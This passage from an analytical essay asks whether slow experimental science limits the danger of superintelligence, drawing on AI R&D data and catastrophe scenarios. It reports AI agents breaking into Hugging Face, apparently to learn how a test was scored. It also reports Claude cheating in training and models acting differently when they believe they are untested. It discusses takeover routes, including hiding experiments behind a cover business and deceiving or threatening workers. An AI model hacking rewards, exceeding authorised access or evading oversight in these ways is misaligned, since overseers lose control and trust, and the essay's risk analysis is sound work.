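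| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them. All three companies have the same total computing power. SlowCorp would surely achieve much less than NormalCorp, since its staff would hardly have time to look at one set of results before planning the next experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if less time and fewer people are so harmful, more of both should bring a correspondingly large gain, and that anyone who disagrees should explain why.

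The substitution formula may explain this. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, a 50-fold cut in thinking makes progress 14 times slower, but a 50-fold increase makes it only 3.5 times faster. With ρ at zero, the effect is sevenfold in both directions. So the thought experiment is good evidence that researchers' time matters at today's companies, but weaker evidence that adding vastly more of it would matter as much.

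### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. The company has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.35 times. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time, and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

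Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Within about a year, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to 52 times. But this task can be scored automatically by timing the code, and code that starts out slow has a lot of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. Speeding up one piece of code 52-fold also doesn't mean that research as a whole speeds up by that much.

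Other figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, and found that a model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

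Naam, who had doubted a rapid Singularity in his 2014 debate with Dvorsky, examined OpenAI's data in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and saw no upward trend in the company's models on real research tasks. If he is right, the rapid gains on tests with a clear score have not carried over to ordinary research work at OpenAI. A flat result on those tasks would not rule out faster progress elsewhere, and neither the data he used nor Anthropic's figures cover the whole feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that current evaluations in general measure parts of the loop, but not how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

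### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on complete research projects. The questions came from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ too much from the data a model was built for. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for chips. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

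Most of the colleagues Kirgis and his team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors'. They gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made similar mistakes.

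The test was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that AI might slow science, were on the team. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in AI research.

The result shows that those agents could not yet replace AI researchers, but it offers little support for the fifth premise. The agents failed because they lacked judgement, which a superintelligence would presumably have, and not because they ran short of computing power. Both Claude agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and didn't use all their chip time.

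METR found a different weakness when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, another small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. Running the same agents for longer would therefore have achieved little, though more capable agents might have found improvements that these missed.

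### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Chollet argued that the growing difficulty of research would cancel out the gains from better automated researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past data that the gains could outweigh the growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues have now worked out a threshold that would determine which view is right, at least in a simplified model.

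They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each full point made research 15% more productive, 0.065 points would make it about 1% more productive, just enough to produce another 1% improvement in efficiency. Progress would then continue at a steady pace without additional people or chips. If the figure were above 15%, progress would speed up by itself, and if it were below 15%, progress would gradually slow down.

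The actual gain in engineers' productivity is estimated at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The estimate assumes that AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the estimate to between 2 and 4% per point.

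Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. Their 15% threshold and 9% figure are both very uncertain. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If nothing else changed, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But the threshold should be higher if research effort has recently grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%.

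The threshold could also rise again after AI crossed it, if automated researchers improved only some parts of AI development. Further progress would then depend more and more on the other parts, by Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drew a related distinction between AI improvements that get more research out of each chip and those that reduce the share of research tasks only people can do. In its model, research needs every kind of task, so abundant cheap agents help little while some tasks still require people. If Kirgis and colleagues are right, those tasks now include much of the judgement in research. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it doesn't settle the dispute over chips.

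### Practice in the world

Even if AI research did take off, the resulting systems might not be good at much else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that skill in most fields requires practice on real problems with honest feedback. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its tests without getting much better at the work they are meant to represent. He cites a finding that, on a well-known programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

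Programming is still the easiest case, because the internet contains a huge amount of code, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of each step. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI that learned more from each example would still need recorded examples. Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI can't check a simulation of a job it doesn't understand, and nobody knows how customers or competitors will react until they do. He accepts that superintelligence is possible but expects it to require years of AI use throughout the economy.

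This extends Kelly's argument from facts to skills. It also fits Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term, with breakthroughs in fields such as mathematics and slow progress in messier ones.

The best reply comes from Forethought's article on data, which distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games. Automated researchers could therefore look for a method that learns as efficiently as people do. An AI trained this way would need no more practice at each job than a person does, and companies might collect the necessary data in a few months.

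Reed anticipates this and doubts that anyone could develop such a method in a data centre without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that the AI could check its progress on the real tasks it had access to. AlphaZero shows that one method can work in different fields, but chess and Go can be simulated perfectly, so it doesn't show how an AI would get its practice in fields where that isn't possible.

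Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion. Today's models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and nobody will have written about a technique that an AI has just invented. But Forethought expects the lack of data to delay every stage by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay would stretch them to 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each would still take half as long as the one before.

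Both sides therefore expect AI to need some practice in the world, and much depends on how quickly it can get that practice. Copies of an AI can practise in many workplaces at once and share what they learn. If a job takes a person 4,000 hours to learn, 1,000 copies could collect that much experience in four hours. This works well for jobs with quick feedback, such as answering customers' questions, but much less well for choosing drug targets, because every copy would have to wait years to find out whether its choices had helped patients.

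## What the argument implies for catastrophic risk

Even if the first five premises of the difficulty argument were true, slow science would make superintelligence less dangerous only if an AI had to discover something new before it could do great harm. That requirement is the sixth premise, and it holds for some catastrophes but not others.

### What a catastrophe requires

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear somewhere in the world. He lists what a security adviser should worry about. The newcomers might seize power themselves, help terrorists kill on a huge scale, or help a government or company dominate everyone else. Even peaceful newcomers might put most other people out of work. This list mostly sorts the dangers by who would cause them, but to judge the sixth premise, we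 have to ask what each danger requires.

Some dangers require new physical science. Amodei mentions mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Such organisms might resist everything that normally breaks living things down. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating them, and a report published with their letter estimated that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might work out how to make them much sooner. But the difficulty argument applies in full here, because nobody has made such an organism and the AI would probably need a long series of experiments.

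Other catastrophes require only existing technology, in larger quantities or available to more people. Amodei fears that a government could use millions of armed drones to control a population, and that AI could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Building factories, obtaining materials and gaining practical skill can take a long time, but the people or AIs involved already know roughly what they are trying to make.

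The evidence on practical skill is mixed. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial of novices are compatible with a doubling but also with no benefit. Both sets of figures are for models now more than a year old.

Some scenarios require only software, money and persuasion. Amodei doubts that an AI would need a body to take control, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He says that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to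 learn how the test was scored.

The agents did no new science, and a failed attempt on a computer usually wastes very little time. But the intrusion was far from a catastrophe, and Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. The intrusion is good evidence that AI systems can cause unauthorised harm without making discoveries, but much weaker evidence that they could cause enough harm to threaten civilisation.

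### The nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario needs new science. Like the story Kelly attacks, it begins with mail-order proteins that form a microscopic factory. The factory then builds more advanced machines, which spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this scenario in 2022 as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a plan at least as good.

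In the essay that discusses band gaps, titotal objects that every stage of this plan would have to work on the first few tries, with almost no experiments. The essay goes through five stages and guesses whether an AI could manage each of them by calculation alone:

| Stage | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Get people to help without making them suspicious | Easy, with a small risk of exposure |
| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely |
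| Use that factory to build a better one | Not without mistakes, but mistakes would cost little |
| Design a weapon that works on every human body | Probably not |
| Coordinate its use across the whole planet | Probably not |

According to titotal, AlphaFold doesn't settle the second stage, because predicting a protein's shape is much easier than predicting how a machine made of proteins will respond to outside forces. If the machine has to react to electrical signals, for example, the AI must also calculate its electrical properties, and that calculation runs into the errors in band gaps again.

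A plan with many stages can fail even when each stage is likely to work. If five independent stages each have a 70% chance of success, all five succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In the essay, titotal is far more pessimistic, and puts the chance that at least one stage is beyond practical calculation at over 99%. If the first stage were certain to succeed and the other four were equally difficult, each of those four would need a chance below about 32% for that figure to hold. titotal presents these numbers as guesses and claims no expertise in biological weapons.

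An AI that couldn't calculate everything would have to run experiments, which would take time and which people might notice. If it needed 200 experiments and each had a 1% chance of exposing it, it would have only about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. titotal therefore suggests that monitoring for experiments by AIs could be an important safety measure.

Another essay by titotal, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, describes an attempt to build such machines. In the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to assemble diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time, and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory. In one early simulation, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, although in a later simulation it succeeded every time. The only experimental team, Philip Moriarty's at the University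 of Nottingham, abandoned diamond after ten months because its surface was so hard to image. The theorists' calculations about the best tool had no practical use until somebody solved that problem.

Based on this history, titotal guesses that the technology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible. But the project was small and short of money, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what a huge effort could achieve. The essay also deliberately leaves out an intelligence explosion. If research went ten times as fast, 60 years would become six. Six years would still rule out Yudkowsky's sudden version, but it is little time to prepare for a weapon of this kind.

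### Replies to the critique

The 17% figure assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI that can predict molecules well enough to build the first factory is more likely to be able to build the second. Suppose its methods are equally likely to be excellent, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or mediocre, with a 45% chance. The average is still 70% per step, but the chance that all five succeed rises to about 40%.

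In an online discussion of this question, two participants disagreed about how much thought alone could achieve. One guessed that 10,000 of the world's best scientists and engineers, with a billion years to think but effectively no useful experiments, would have a 40% chance of designing such nanotechnology. The other, who said he runs a company that is trying to build it, compared this to asking them how many fingers he was holding behind his back. The comparison is unfair, because scientists can use known physics to predict a great deal about molecules, but not how many fingers he is holding up. But he also said that researchers' very precise predictions from simplified simulations had failed in the laboratory. An AI that ran no experiments of its own would have trouble telling which of its models to trust.

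He concluded that the work would take years and couldn't plausibly be done in secret. But the example of his own company suggests that an AI with enough money might not need secrecy. It could set up an ordinary business and describe its experiments as research on materials or medicines, which might be true most of the time. People would see the experiments without knowing what they were for. This weakens the calculation about 200 experiments, although an inspector might still recognise the work in its later stages, when it could no longer pass for something harmless.

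An AI could also choose a plan that tolerates mistakes. Killing everyone in the same second leaves no room for error, but an AI that gradually gains money and influence can lose some of both and try again. titotal largely agrees, doubting that a real AI would choose the nanotechnology plan and calling for similar analysis of more practical ones.

Readers of the history also disagreed about how much the failure of one scenario should count against the general claim that AI could defeat humanity. One thought that people who had often repeated the scenario should become at least somewhat less confident. Another replied that it had only ever been an example. How much the failure should count depends on why the scenario fails. If there were ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%, and removing one would reduce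 it only to 87%. But if that route failed because of something that also affects the other nine, such as the need for experiments, and their chances fell to 10% each, the overall chance would drop to 61%. titotal denied that the history was ever meant to refute AI risk as a whole.

The participant who gave the 40% estimate thought the dispute mattered little, because weaker AIs would have made humans obsolete long before anything could design nanotechnology by thought alone. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how AI might gain such a position, mainly through AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting it because it is useful to them. It cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

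A survey of office habits doesn't show that people are losing control. But people wouldn't need any laboratory discoveries to eventually hand over so many decisions to AIs that they can't take them back. The difficulty argument applies here only through its fifth premise, because slow AI research would delay the AIs themselves.

### Whether slow science leaves time to respond

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that people will have time to adapt. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because a new AI method has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to learn to use it. Electric motors did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory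 owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast an AI can learn from the world. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to collect data. Experiments on people, such as drug trials or new economic policies, burden society, so Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't let AI developers rapidly expand them. Gradual change would also give people a chance to learn from small failures. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that interrupt trading when prices move too sharply.

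In reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users of AI, not the most cautious, determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The article also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so slow learning may be a weakness of current AI rather than unavoidable. This is a fair point about driving, although teenagers start with some sixteen years' experience of moving objects. The argument doesn't apply to questions such as whether a drug is safe after ten years.

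Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for calm about attacks therefore rests on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that find security flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have generally made good use of them. Biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical knowledge as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not an AI is involved. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the 2025 essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

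Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience assumes that somebody will pay for it and organise it. They admit that governments have done little so far, and they think openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. If so, a ten-year delay in laboratory science would not protect a hospital whose computers are vulnerable now.

### Slow defences

People would spend much of any extra time on research, which is often empirical too. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is an example. Amodei writes that it is hard to predict an AI's behaviour from first principles. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling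 Claude that cheating was allowed because it would help researchers understand the tasks. Hardly anyone would have predicted the problem or the solution by reasoning alone.

Most alignment experiments run on computers, so they should speed up along with the rest of AI research. But it is easier to measure whether a program runs faster than whether an AI can be trusted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model so that it believed nobody was testing it, its behaviour got worse. There may be no safe way to test how an AI behaves once it has real power, which is the most important question. If feedback on trustworthiness is slower than feedback on abilities, the difficulty argument is a reason to expect safety research to fall behind.

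Medical defences have a similar disadvantage. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to detect it, develop vaccines or treatments, and deliver them to huge numbers of patients. Clinical trials would delay protection against an engineered disease, as they did with Covid-19, while an attacker who didn't care about side effects could skip trials. Some defences avoid much of this delay because people could put them in place before anyone knew what the next pathogen would be. Amodei mentions better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects air.

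Slow science is reassuring only if it delays dangerous inventions more than it delays protection against them. That is plausible for mirror life, since creating it would take years of new research, which people could ban or monitor. It is much less plausible for a known disease or a cyberattack.

A moderate speedup could also be too fast for institutions. Amodei forecasts that biology will advance at about ten times the normal pace, even allowing for slow experiments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology advanced at ten times today's pace, a delay that long would span 230 years of progress at the current rate. AI might help officials work faster, but legislatures would still have to agree, and countries that distrust one another would still have to negotiate.

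### How soon robots could replace people

An AI that depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips has a strong reason not to kill them. titotal observes that humans can survive without electricity and computers, but an AI can't. In an open conflict, people could shut down the power supply, though they would suffer terribly too. This protection lasts until robots can take over the work, which *Contra EY* estimates would take 30 years or more. That is roughly how long people might need if they had to invent everything at their usual speed.

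Two people who expect much faster change discussed the question after one of them published a fictional history of the coming decades. In the story, AIs do AI research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, but they still sometimes need expensive experiments. Eventually hardly anything is held up by a lack of intelligence, so people barely notice that the AIs keep getting smarter. The other agreed that a superintelligence would face many bottlenecks, but thought they would cause much less delay. He read the story as having the economy double about once a year for decades, whereas he expected a robot economy "comparable to grass" in only a year or two, though he wasn't confident in that estimate. He presumably meant an economy in which machines copy themselves about as quickly as grass grows.

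The slower of these forecasts is still extremely fast. At its recent growth rate of around 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Accepting that bottlenecks exist is therefore little help in judging the danger without an estimate of how long they last. Neither participant had direct evidence of that, because nobody has built an economy that runs without human labour.

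A slow transition to robots would protect people more from being killed than from losing control. An AI that still needed human workers could employ, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers have long done.

### Whether readers can relax

Kelly's premises support part of his conclusion. They make it very unlikely that superintelligence would transform biology or physics overnight, so people who fear a completely new weapon in the first week have good reason to worry less.

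Kelly's "You can relax" is a much broader claim, which would follow only if all serious dangers required discoveries and those discoveries took so long that nobody alive today needed to worry about them. His examples of ageing, fusion and colliders provide no evidence for the first condition, since none concerns a computer intrusion, a drone factory or an official who lets an AI make decisions. He considerably weakens his case for the second when he says he has no doubt that a superintelligent machine would speed up science.

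Kelly's advice also weakens the best reason for reassurance, which is that people could use the extra years to improve defences, test AI systems and agree on rules. People who followed his advice would see little reason to do any of that.
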